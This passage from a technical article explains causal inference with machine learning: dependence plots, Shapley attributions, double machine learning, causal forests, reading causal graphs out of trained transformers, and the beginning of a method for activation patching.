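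Zhao and Hastie do not conclude that the drop is causal, because adjusting for the other variables may not remove all the confounding. The three learners' agreement on a sudden drop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three are built from trees, which approximate curves by steps. The causal reading also assumes that pollution affects none of the other inputs. Zhao and Hastie call this reasonable, but the inputs include the share of poorer residents, which pollution may raise by causing richer people to move away.

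In the same data, adjustment reversed the direction of another relationship. Prices tend to be higher further from the main centres of employment, but the random forest's curves fall with distance, with most of the drop very close to the city. Zhao and Hastie recommend treating such a result as a hypothesis for a more carefully designed study.

### Letting the mediators respond

Suppose a model trained on all three inputs in the linear world has learned the true equation, f = X + M + 3Z. Its partial dependence plot for X has slope 1, because the plot holds the mediator M fixed and so leaves out the half of X's effect that goes through M. Retraining the model without M would raise the slope to 2, but an outside auditor may be unable to retrain it.

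Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2024), offer a solution that works with the existing model. The analyst supplies a structural causal model of the inputs. For each case, the procedure sets X to x, recalculates every input that X affects while keeping that case's noise, and runs f on the result. Plotting the average output against x gives the *total dependence plot*. Suppose a case has X = 0.5, Z = 0.2 and M = 0.9, and its output is 2. The noise in its M is 0.4, so setting X to 1.5 moves M to 1.9 and the output to 4. The slope of the total dependence plot is therefore 2, the total effect. Partial dependence would leave M at 0.9 and give an output of 3.

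Loftus and colleagues also prove that a partial dependence plot always shows the direct effect of an input on the model's output, with every other input held at its recorded value. A set of these plots can therefore lead readers into the Table 2 fallacy. When X and Z are the only inputs, the plot for X also shows its total effect, but the plot for Z shows only its direct effect. Total dependence plots show total effects for both.

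The two kinds of plot can show opposite trends. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins and other molecules in human cells, and examined how its prediction for one protein, p44/42, depended on another, PKA. As PKA increased, the prediction fell if the other molecules stayed fixed, but rose if they responded according to the accepted biological diagram.

Their simulated example also shows a model getting a direct effect wrong. In the simulation, parents' income raises school funding, which raises graduates' salaries, but income lowers salaries if funding stays the same. A random forest's partial dependence plot for income sloped gently upwards, although the true direct effect is negative. Income almost completely determines funding, so the forest had few cases from which to learn the effect of income alone. Collinearity causes the same problem in linear regression,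 but there a large standard error would have warned the user.

*Accumulated local effects* plots rely less on unrealistic cases. They average the model's local slope only over cases whose X is already near x, then add up those slopes. But they still hold the other inputs fixed, and they still have slope 1 for X in the linear world. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, argues that interpreting any such plot requires knowing how the inputs affect one another. In one of Zhao's examples, a model outputs X₂, so X₁ seems irrelevant. But if X₂ is the product of X₁ and another random sign, intervening to flip X₁ also flips X₂, and therefore every output.

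A total dependence plot is only as reliable as the causal model behind it. When the analyst is unsure of that model, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves from several candidate causal models. Even with the right causal model of the inputs, the plot shows how the prediction responds to a change in an input, and the outcome may respond differently.

### Shapley attributions

*Shapley values* divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the expected output changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The interventional version draws values for the unrevealed inputs from the whole dataset, as partial dependence does, while the conditional version draws them from cases that match the inputs already revealed. Suppose the model is f = x₁,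 which does not use x₂, and both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. For a case where both equal 1, the interventional version assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. In the conditional version, revealing x₂ first raises the expected output to 0.8, so averaging over both orders gives 0.4 to x₂ and 0.6 to x₁. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. The interventional version is the right one for finding causes in the model, since changing x₂ in the example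 does not change the output.

Neither version identifies causes in the world. For the model f = X + M + 3Z, the interventional value of X is one point per unit, so it again leaves out the effect of X through M. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) tested importance scores on simulated data with nine variables and a known causal structure. Shapley values and other importance scores from random forests and neural networks were low for some variables that were causally central and strongly correlated with the outcome. If X affects Y only through M, an accurate model that includes M gains nothing from X, so a low score for X describes that model correctly. But a researcher who used the score to screen for risk factors would discard a real cause. Vowels, who had earlier used such scores for this kind of research, advises against it.

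### Double machine learning

The function 2.4X + 2.4Z² was a good predictor with a bad slope. *Double machine learning*, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, avoids reading the effect off a predictor of Y. In its basic form it assumes that Y = θX + g(C) + noise, where θ is the effect and g can be any function of the controls. The steps are:

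1. Split the data at random into several parts, or folds, often five or ten.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to train one model that predicts Y from the controls and another that predicts X from the controls.
3. In the fold left out of training, subtract the predictions from the actual values of Y and X, which leaves two sets of residuals.
4. Pool the residuals from all the folds and regress those of Y on those of X. The slope is the estimate of θ.

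This is the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell procedure with a flexible predictor in place of the linear one. It requires new models, because an existing predictor of Y that takes X as an input can't be used in step 2.

In the curved world, X = Z² + noise and Y = 2X + 3Z² + noise, so the best predictions from Z are Z² for X and 5Z² for Y. With perfect learners, the residual of X is its own noise and the residual of Y is twice that plus the noise in Y, so regressing the residual of Y on the residual of X gives a slope of 2, the true effect. But most real learners use regularization, which pulls their predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise, and this leaves some confounding in the residuals.

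A simpler approach is to estimate only the confounder's contribution to Y (here 3Z²), subtract it from Y, and regress the rest on X. The table compares this with double machine learning when the learners capture only part of the variation due to Z².

| Share of the confounding captured | Subtracting a fitted outcome term | Taking residuals of both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 2.22 |
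| 90% | 2.2 | 2.06 |
| 99% | 2.02 | 2.0006 |

The numbers follow from the omitted-variable formula. At 80%, the subtraction leaves 0.6Z² in Y. X still contains all of its confounding, and the slope of Z² on X is ⅔, so the bias is 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4. When we take residuals of both variables, the residual of Y minus twice the residual of X again leaves 0.6Z². But the residual of X contains only 0.2Z², and the slope of Z² on it is 0.4/1.08, or about 0.37, so the bias is 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22.

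At 90% both of these factors are about half as large, so the bias falls to about a quarter, while the bias of the simple subtraction only halves. The estimate is biased only to the extent that leftover confounding in Y correlates with leftover confounding in X, so the bias is a product of two errors. Small mistakes in the helper models therefore have almost no effect on the estimate, a property statisticians call *Neyman orthogonality*.

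The two helper models affect the estimate slightly differently. A perfect model of X removes the bias even if the model of Y is poor. With a perfect model of Y but an 80% model of X, the estimate is 1.85, because the error in X also enters the leftover in Y.

Even when the bias is a product of small errors, it can be too large. With 10,000 cases the standard error in this example is about 0.01, so a bias of 0.06 would put the true value far outside the confidence interval. The bias has to shrink faster than the standard error, which is proportional to 1/√n for n cases, so a common benchmark is that each learner's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, warn that no known method achieves this for arbitrary functions of many variables, and that many theoretical guarantees don't cover standard software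 with its default settings.

The folds deal with a different problem, overfitting. If the model of Y memorized 20% of the noise in each training case, taking residuals on those same cases would also remove 20% of the real relationship. With a perfect model of X, the slope would then be 1.6 instead of 2. Using folds prevents this because each case's residuals come from models that were not trained on that case and so cannot have memorized its noise. Because the division into folds is random, Ahrens and colleagues advise repeating the procedure with different divisions and reporting the median. In a study of 656 households, five repetitions gave estimates between 3,204 and 3,486 dollars for one effect of a hospital stay on medical spending, a spread of about 30% of the standard error.

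For a yes-or-no treatment, one version starts from partial dependence. It takes the difference between the plot's heights at 1 and 0 and adds a correction based on the model's errors, giving more weight to patients who got a treatment they were unlikely to get. In the hospital that gives intensive care to a random half of its asthmatics, if a model predicts 20% deaths for asthmatics in ordinary care when the truth is 24%, partial dependence shows 12 lives saved per 100 asthmatics instead of 16. Half of the asthmatics got ordinary care, the model missed 4 deaths per 100 among them, and each has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so the correction is 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4, which brings the estimate to 16. If the analyst wrongly thinks that 60% got ordinary care, the correction is about 3.3 and the estimate is 15.3, which is still much closer to 16 than 12 is.

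This version also gives the average that counts each patient equally, which is 8 per 100 in that hospital. Regressing residuals on residuals would give about 10 even with perfect learners, because it weights patients as linear regression does.

Ahrens and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation based on 9,915 American households. They estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan, adds to a household's financial assets. The true effect in the simulation was $6,889. The uncorrected difference, which is what a partial dependence plot would show, was off by $644 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 81.5% of the time. With the correction and the folds, the average error fell to $47 and the intervals contained the true effect 94.5% of the time.

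The estimate can still depend heavily on the choice of learner. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 task postings on Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to estimate how the pay offered affects the time a job takes to fill. The controls included numerical summaries of each job's text from a language model. Twelve learners gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. The extreme estimates came from neural networks that predicted badly, and their standard errors were above 3, so they are weak evidence against the other estimates. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85% of the variance in filling time and 74% of that in pay, and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. A weighted combination of all twelve learners gave −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020.

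Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying varied learners and checking how well each predicts the held-out folds. This is a useful check on the learners, but it doesn't test whether the controls are the right ones.

### Effects that differ between people

A single θ is of limited use to a doctor choosing whom to treat. *Causal forests* estimate how an effect varies with people's characteristics. They are like random forests, but each tree splits the data into groups that differ in their response to treatment instead of their outcome. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) describes the version for randomized data. For each possible split, the tree estimates the effect on each side as the difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated cases. The split's score is the squared difference between the two effects, multiplied by the share of cases on each side.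 If one patient in five has asthma and intensive care saves 16 per 100 asthmatics and 6 per 100 others, a split on asthma scores 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16, while a split on an irrelevant variable scores about 0. To estimate the effect for one person, the forest takes the effect in that person's group in each tree and averages over the trees.

Searching through many splits tends to pick ones where chance has exaggerated the difference in effect between groups. Standard software therefore uses *honest* estimation, in which one part of the data chooses the groups and the other part estimates the effects within them. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) notes that this makes the confidence intervals for each group valid but leaves less data for finding the groups. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy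 of forests that used all the data for both tasks. The disadvantage was greatest where effects varied a lot. Someone who wants to report an effect for a particular group has good reason to use honest estimation anyway, while someone who only wants to target a treatment well can compare both methods.

With observational data, causal forests need adequate controls and overlap, as the other methods do, and the overlap must hold within each group they compare.

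### Compared with regression

Unlike linear regression, these methods don't require the analyst to specify the functional form in advance, such as by guessing that age matters through its square or that two controls interact. Double machine learning also keeps an attractive feature of regression, a single estimate with a standard error.

The flexible form can also reveal uncertainty that a linear regression understates. Suppose the noise in X's equation in the curved world has variance 0.01, so that X nearly equals Z². With 200 cases, a regression on X and Z gives an estimate of about 5, with a standard error of about 0.05. Double machine learning with perfect learners gives estimates centred on the true value of 2, but with a standard error of about 0.7, because little variation in X remains after removing the part explained by Z².

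An unrecorded confounder biases both methods. If a variable U with variance 1 is added to the equations for both X and Y in the original curved world but left out of the data, even perfect learners give an estimate of 2.5, and more data only narrow the interval around that number. Bad controls also do the same harm as before. In the linear world with normal noise, double machine learning gives the same answer as least squares for each set of controls.

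Comparisons with randomized trials can help show how much unmeasured confounding matters in practice. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, compared estimates from double machine learning with those from 37 trials of American job-training and employment programmes. They used tax records to predict what participants would have earned without the programme, and from this estimated its effect on annual earnings. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical error of double machine learning was $2,073, of which bias alone would account for $1,717. The typical sampling error of the trials was $2,126.

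Two older regression-style specifications had typical biases of $4,485 and $3,960, about 2.5 times as large. More data hardly reduced these biases, and boosted trees did little better when given only the few variables that earlier studies had. The gain came from combining long work histories with models flexible enough to use them. A model of earnings alone did about as well as one combined with a model of who enrols. The regularization bias that this extra step removes may have been small because the data covered the whole adult population.

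The evidence is strong for job training, but it may not carry over to other subjects. Chetty and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook advertisements by Gordon and colleagues, in which double machine learning remained badly biased despite very large datasets, because the system choosing who saw each advertisement used information the researchers didn't have. They also cite 2025 work by Bernard and colleagues, who found substantial bias in the small datasets typical of trials in developing countries. Past earnings capture much of what leads people to enrol in job training, and neither of those settings had a comparable measure. Even for a new training programme similar to the 37, Chetty and colleagues put the margin of error at about $4,063 a year, so their method could not reliably distinguish a programme that raises earnings by $3,000 from one that has no effect.

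## Reading a causal graph of the world out of a trained network

The back-door criterion and total dependence plots both require a causal diagram that the analyst must supply. *Causal discovery* is the attempt to estimate this diagram from data. A network that predicts well may already have learned part of it, and several groups have tried to extract a causal diagram of the world from a trained network. Their results range from a proof that this can succeed to a study of gene networks in which very simple statistics outperformed this approach. The results differ mostly because the data and assumptions differ in how much they establish about cause and effect before anyone examines the network.

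### Causal discovery and Granger causality

Data recorded at a single moment usually don't determine the direction of every arrow. Holding Z fixed removes the association between X and Y in X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y, so independence tests can't distinguish these three diagrams. They can identify the collider X → Z ← Y, because holding Z fixed in that diagram creates an association between X and Y.

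Timing helps identify causes because causes come before their effects. In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on this order. X *Granger-causes* Y if past values of X improve a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past. The traditional version compares two linear regressions, one with the past of X and one without.

A barometer can pass Granger's test as a cause of wind, although moving its needle by hand would not affect the wind. Suppose air pressure varies at random from hour to hour with variance 1. The barometer shows the pressure of one hour earlier plus noise, and the wind is twice the pressure of two hours earlier plus noise, with each noise term having variance 1. A forecast of the wind from its own past has an error variance of 5, and adding the barometer's last reading reduces this to 3. If the analyst also includes past pressure, the error variance falls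 to 1, and the barometer reading no longer improves the forecast. Granger's test is a regression with many controls, so a missing confounder distorts its result as it would in any other regression.

### The gradient-energy criterion

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, extended Granger's idea to non-linear forecasters and proved when it finds the true causes. In their setting, each variable is a function of earlier values of its direct causes, its own noise and perhaps some unrecorded influences. They make four main assumptions:

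1. *Conditional exogeneity:* once we know a variable's direct causes, the unrecorded influences on it are unrelated to the rest of the recorded past.
2. *No instantaneous effects:* every cause acts with a delay of at least one time step.
3. *Lag-window coverage:* the forecaster's window reaches back far enough to include every direct cause.
4. *Faithfulness:* no exact coincidence hides a direct cause from the data.

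Unrecorded air pressure violates conditional exogeneity. Monthly data on prices that respond within days violate the assumption of no instantaneous effects. Faithfulness fails if, for example, Y is a noise term distributed symmetrically around zero, and X only determines whether its sign is flipped. Y then depends on X in every case, but the distribution of Y is the same whatever X is.

Under these assumptions, a past value x of some variable is a direct cause of Y exactly when

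E[(∂ log p(Y | past) / ∂x)²] > 0

Here p(Y | past) is the probability density of Y given all the recorded past values. The derivative measures how much a small change in x alone would alter the density at the observed value of Y. Wang and colleagues square it, average it over the data and call the result the *score gradient energy*.

If the noise in Y is normal with constant variance, the score gradient energy equals the average squared slope of the best forecast, divided by the noise variance. In a linear regression that slope is the coefficient on X, so the criterion only requires a nonzero coefficient. Non-linear models can detect dependence that a linear regression misses. If Y = X² + noise and X is standard normal, the regression coefficient is 0 however much data there is, but the true curve has slope 2X, and the average of its square is 4.

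The full criterion also detects a cause that changes only the spread of Y. If Y is normal with mean 0 and variance e^X, the best forecast is 0 for every X, so its slope is 0, but the score gradient energy is ½. Wang and colleagues trained their forecasters to minimize squared error and used the simpler slope-based version, which would miss such a cause.

If x is not a direct cause, it adds nothing to a forecast that already uses all the direct causes, so the derivative is zero everywhere. If x is a direct cause, the derivative cannot be zero everywhere, because Y would then be independent of x given the rest of the past, which faithfulness rules out. The proof also requires that past values can occur in any combination within their ranges, a condition similar to the overlap that was missing from the pneumonia records.

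Despite the paper's title, the argument applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution closely enough, not just to transformers. The gradient describes only causes in the model, and the four assumptions are needed to infer causes in the world from it. Even then, each edge of the graph represents a direct effect with the rest of the past held fixed, so reading the scores as total effects is the Table 2 fallacy.

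### From a trained forecaster to a graph

Wang and colleagues extract the graph in four steps:

1. Rescale the series to equal variance and train a transformer to predict the next value of every series from a window of past values.
2. Trace each forecast back to its inputs with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which here multiplies each input by a modified gradient that is less noisy than the ordinary one.
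3. For each combination of input series, lag and target, average the absolute scores over many time points.
4. For each target, keep the k inputs with the highest averages as its direct causes.

The last step is necessary because a trained network's scores are never exactly zero. The analyst has to choose k, and the theorem does not specify how.

Wang and colleagues found that attention weights, which show the positions each head draws on, were much better for reading the graph in a one-layer transformer than in a deep one, where they revealed little about it. After the first layer, the stream at a position also contains information from other positions. Suppose a first-layer head copies the value of Z into X's position, and a second-layer head that helps forecast Y puts all its weight on that position. If the second head uses only the copied part, the forecast depends on Z alone, but the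 attention weights suggest that it depends on X. A large weight can also be irrelevant because later layers don't use what the head adds to the stream. Gradients avoid both problems because they account for every path from an input to the output.

### How well the procedure recovers known graphs

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated series with known graphs. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported edges that are real) with recall (the share of real edges found), so a perfect graph scores 1. The three methods compared with the transformer are linear. VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS fit linear equations to past values, and this version of PCMCI tests for linear association while holding other past values fixed.

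| Simulated data | Transformer | VAR-LiNGAM | DYNOTEARS | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Linear, lags up to 25 steps | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Non-linear, 25 variables | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Neural-network functions, added noise | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Neural-network functions, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

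In every row of linear data, at least one linear method matches the transformer. VAR-LiNGAM's performance drops sharply at long lags, but non-linearity is not the cause, because DYNOTEARS, another linear method, did well on the same data. On non-linear data, the transformer does far better than VAR-LiNGAM, but PCMCI comes close to the transformer in one row and beats it in another, even though PCMCI tests only for linear association.

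The transformer also needs a lot of data. The simulated series had between 50,000 and a million time points, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that traditional methods do well on linear data with fewer. The problem is worse when the causal structure changes over time. After a million time points, the transformer's F1 score was 0.79 when the series contained two different linear structures and 0.25 when it contained ten.

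Wang and colleagues also used three benchmark datasets based on real air-quality, traffic and medical series. A simplified one-layer transformer had AUCs of 0.87 for air quality, 0.70 for traffic and 0.72 for the medical data. A small two-layer network without attention, read out in the same way, had 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, so the transformer design was not the deciding factor. A linear autoregression had 0.62, 0.63 and 0.71.

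Starting from an existing model is less promising for now. Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of series, made good forecasts on three simulated linear datasets without further training, but the causal graphs read out of it were poor. Fine-tuning it on those datasets improved both the forecasts and the graphs.

Hidden variables lower the scores, as the theory predicts, but the experiment exaggerates the effect. F1 fell from 0.95 with no hidden variables to 0.86 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.60 with ten. Recall stayed at 1.00, so all the loss was in precision. Judging from these scores, the method kept three causes for each of the ten recorded variables, or 30 edges in total. With ten variables hidden, only about 13 real edges remained among the recorded ones, so even a perfect ranking would have given about 17 false edges and the same F1. DYNOTEARS, which can report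 fewer edges, still scored 0.93.

Hidden common causes can still produce false edges that no choice of k would remove. When pressure is left out of the barometer example, the best forecast of the wind rises by 1 for each unit of the last reading. The average squared slope is therefore 1, and more data will not lower it. Wang and colleagues suggest passing the transformer's graph to a discovery method that allows for hidden causes. In their simulations, this made the graphs much more accurate.

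### A graph decoded from TabPFN

Most tables have no time order, so something else has to determine the direction of the arrows. TabPFN is a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. Its developers pretrained it only on synthetic tables generated from random structural causal models. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) examines whether TabPFN's activations contain the causal graph of a table it has not seen.

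The researchers froze TabPFN's weights and trained a second network, the decoder, to turn TabPFN's activations into a probability for each possible arrow in the causal graph. Training took 100,000 steps with 32 synthetic tables each, and the decoder was given each table's true graph as the correct answer. Each of the 500 test tables had 5 to 20 variables, 300 ordinary rows, and 300 rows in which the generator had set one variable by intervention. A label marked each value set this way.

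The decoded graphs had higher AUROCs than those from three conventional discovery methods, one of which the researchers ran on only 50 tables because it required so much computation. Their AUROCs were nearly as high as those of graphs from AVICI, a network trained specifically for causal discovery. Average precision, which penalizes false arrows more when real ones are rare, fell as the number of variables grew. Activations from layers 4 to 6 of TabPFN's 12 layers gave the best graphs.

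To test whether TabPFN's training mattered, the researchers also trained decoders on a version of TabPFN with random weights, on a version deliberately trained to classify badly, and on the data as they entered TabPFN's main layers. All three controls gave worse graphs than the original network, so the pretrained layers contribute something.

The decoder and its associated inputs account for 3.6 million of the combined system's 6 million parameters. When the researchers removed the decoder and used TabPFN's own layers instead, the results were the worst of the three designs they compared. They conclude that the decoder's design matters about as much as the choice of encoder.

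A decoder trained on millions of correct answers can learn to do causal discovery, as long as the activations preserve the relevant statistics of the table. Random weights would scramble those statistics, so the decoder could do better on the pretrained network's activations even if that network computed only associations. The experiment shows that a graph is easier to decode from TabPFN's activations than from the controls, but not that TabPFN uses a graph to make predictions. Testing that would require changing the activations and observing how the predictions change. The labelled interventions also gave the decoder evidence about causal direction that ordinary records lack.

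A transformer can carry out causal discovery in principle. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it reproduced each update of a standard discovery algorithm. It matched the algorithm to within rounding error, and so returned the same wrong graphs wherever the algorithm failed. The ordinary attention models they trained for the task did not learn it reliably. Even if we could prove that a network runs a discovery algorithm, we would still have to ask whether that algorithm's assumptions hold for the data.

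### Attention between genes

Biologists want to know which genes regulate which others. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Some researchers treat strong attention between two genes in these models as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, examined this practice with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. The main data came from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in a human cell line and recorded which other genes changed in activity.

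For 280 suppressed genes, Geneformer's attention predicted which genes changed with an AUROC of 0.704. Correlation between the activity of two genes did equally well, at 0.703. Both did worse than three statistics that do not depend on which gene was suppressed: how much a gene's activity varies between cells, its average activity, and how often the measurement fails to detect it. These three had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, so a method can predict many of the changes without using any information about regulation.

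Together, these simple statistics gave an AUROC of 0.895, and adding attention changed it by −0.0004. The test used 559,720 pairs of genes, so it could almost certainly have detected an improvement of 0.005.

In a second cell line, adding attention to the three simple statistics improved the AUROC by only 0.0001. Variance alone reached 0.866, compared with 0.747 for attention and 0.658 for correlation. Comparing attention only with correlation would therefore be misleading, because attention's clear advantage might look like evidence that Geneformer had learned about regulation.

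Kendiukhov also removed attention heads from Geneformer, the kind of intervention the next section covers. He first ranked all 324 heads by how well they matched a database of known regulatory links. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 caused no significant loss, but removing 20 random heads lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.697.

This finding is less informative than the comparison with simple statistics. The baseline score of 0.704 is for attention in layer 13 of 18. If Kendiukhov measured the effect of removals in that same layer, removing heads from later layers could not have changed the score. The signal that matches the database is concentrated in late layers, while random heads come from early layers too, which alone could explain why removing random heads did more harm.

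The study also lacks a positive control, a realistic case in which the same tests recover known regulatory links. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and notes that no accepted standard exists for the whole genome. Attention is a poor guide to the graph in deep transformers even on simulated data, so the results count against attention maps more than against the networks as a whole. Other activations could still contain information about regulation.

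### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can predict time-ordered data with no hidden causes almost perfectly and still not learn the mechanism behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

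Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of this force, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

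Vafa and colleagues call their general method an *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tune a network on many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the true state of the system, such as the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planets. A network that has learned to represent this state should give similar outputs for similar states and different outputs for different ones, but the orbit transformer did neither reliably.

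The probe also gave poor results for networks trained on the board game Othello, although about 90% of their top predictions were legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned such networks to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

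A similar shortcut works for predicting orbits. Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by forces. Both methods give the same predictions for undisturbed orbits, but their predictions differ under interventions. If the sun disappeared, a planet would move off in a straight line, whereas extending the ellipse would predict that it keeps orbiting. Training only on undisturbed orbits therefore does not favour either method.

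Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs. The result then depended on how many past positions the transformer could use:

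| Positions available | Variance explained: forces | Variance explained: ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

These figures come from linear readouts of the network's activations. With 100 positions, the transformer mostly represented ellipses, and with two it mostly represented forces. The 100-position version predicted better, so an analyst who chose the most accurate network would have chosen the one that represents forces less well. Similarly, the best-fitting linear regression is not always the right one for a causal question.

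Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not know how many positions it needs or which quantities to look for in the activations. As with TabPFN, successfully reading the forces out of the activations doesn't prove that the network uses them to make its predictions.

### When good decisions require a causal model

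A system may be able to predict undisturbed data without causal knowledge, but it needs causal knowledge to perform well under enough different interventions. Richens and Everitt proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) for agents, meaning systems that choose a decision to maximize a known measure of success, or utility. This includes classifiers, which choose a label. The paper considers *local* interventions, each of which sets a variable to a constant or to a function of its own value, for example by adding 2 to it.

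Suppose we know an agent's decisions under all local interventions and all random mixtures of them, and that these decisions are always the best possible. Suppose also that the agent's decision does not influence the variables that affect the utility, and that the best decision depends on how those variables are distributed. Then for almost all such decision problems, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all those variables. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, we can still recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

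The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether Y will be 0 or 1, and the chance that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is an unknown q. We tell the agent that we will apply do(X = 1) with probability p, and do(Y = 0) otherwise. Y will then be 1 with probability pq, so the best guess changes from 0 to 1 when pq reaches 0.5. If the agent changes its guess at p = 0.625, q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with do(X = 0) shows whether X affects Y.

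The theorem is consistent with Pearl's ladder because it assumes good decisions under interventions, which a network trained on passive records may not make. Richens and Everitt point out that in a classification task, even unlimited data on the features and labels generally don't reveal whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. A classifier that adapts to interventions on both must have got this information from somewhere else. To check whether the pneumonia networks met the theorem's conditions, the hospital would need to know how asthmatics fare under ordinary care, which is what it wanted to find out.

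The theorem also concerns an agent's behaviour rather than its activations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theorem leaves open whether and how the agent represents the causal model internally. The extraction procedure assumes unlimited exact queries, and how badly it degrades with a finite sample of decisions is an open problem.

Later work covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can work out from its policy how the environment responds to each action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although random behaviour makes the recovered model less accurate.

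### Where the causal information comes from

In all the positive results, something other than accurate prediction determines the direction of the arrows. Wang and colleagues rely on time order. The TabPFN decoder had labelled interventions and the true graphs of its training tables, and Richens and Everitt assume near-optimal decisions under interventions. Geneformer's attention had no comparable information because its training data were snapshots of cells with no time order.

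Wang and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the orbit transformer, even though its inputs were ordered in time. The theorem requires past positions to vary independently, and without noise they can't. A planet's next position follows from its last two positions, or equally well from a few much earlier ones, so the data don't show which positions matter. This is an extreme form of the collinearity that makes regression coefficients unstable. Liu and colleagues removed the alternatives themselves by restricting the transformer to the last two positions.

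The positive results also depend on measuring the right variables. The TabPFN study and the main simulations by Wang and colleagues used generated data with no hidden common causes, but real cells and patients are subject to many influences that nobody recorded.

For a time series where the four assumptions are plausible, a sensible first step is to regress each variable on the past values of all the variables. If the relationships are linear, this finds the same edges as the gradient criterion and gives a standard error for each coefficient. The list of the top k causes has no such measure of uncertainty, though Wang and colleagues suggest checking how much an edge's rank varies across time points. When effects are curved or depend on one another, a network can find edges that the regression misses, provided the series is long enough to train it.

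## Intervening on a network's internal parts

Using a trained network to infer causes in the world requires strong assumptions about the data. Causes inside the network are easier to study because researchers can run it twice with only one internal change between the runs, so the comparison needs no control variables. The hard steps are choosing what to change and inferring the changed part's role from the effect.

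### The procedure

Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we want to know which of its parts supply the city. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this example to explain the method. The steps are:

1. Fix the behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris".
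2. Build pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
3. Choose the units to test, such as the output of each attention head.
4. Choose the value that will replace a unit's activation. In activation patching, this is the unit's value on the other input.
5. Run the model, overwrite the activation, and let every later part recompute.
6. Measure how far the number from step 1 has moved. Repeat for every unit and average over many pairs.

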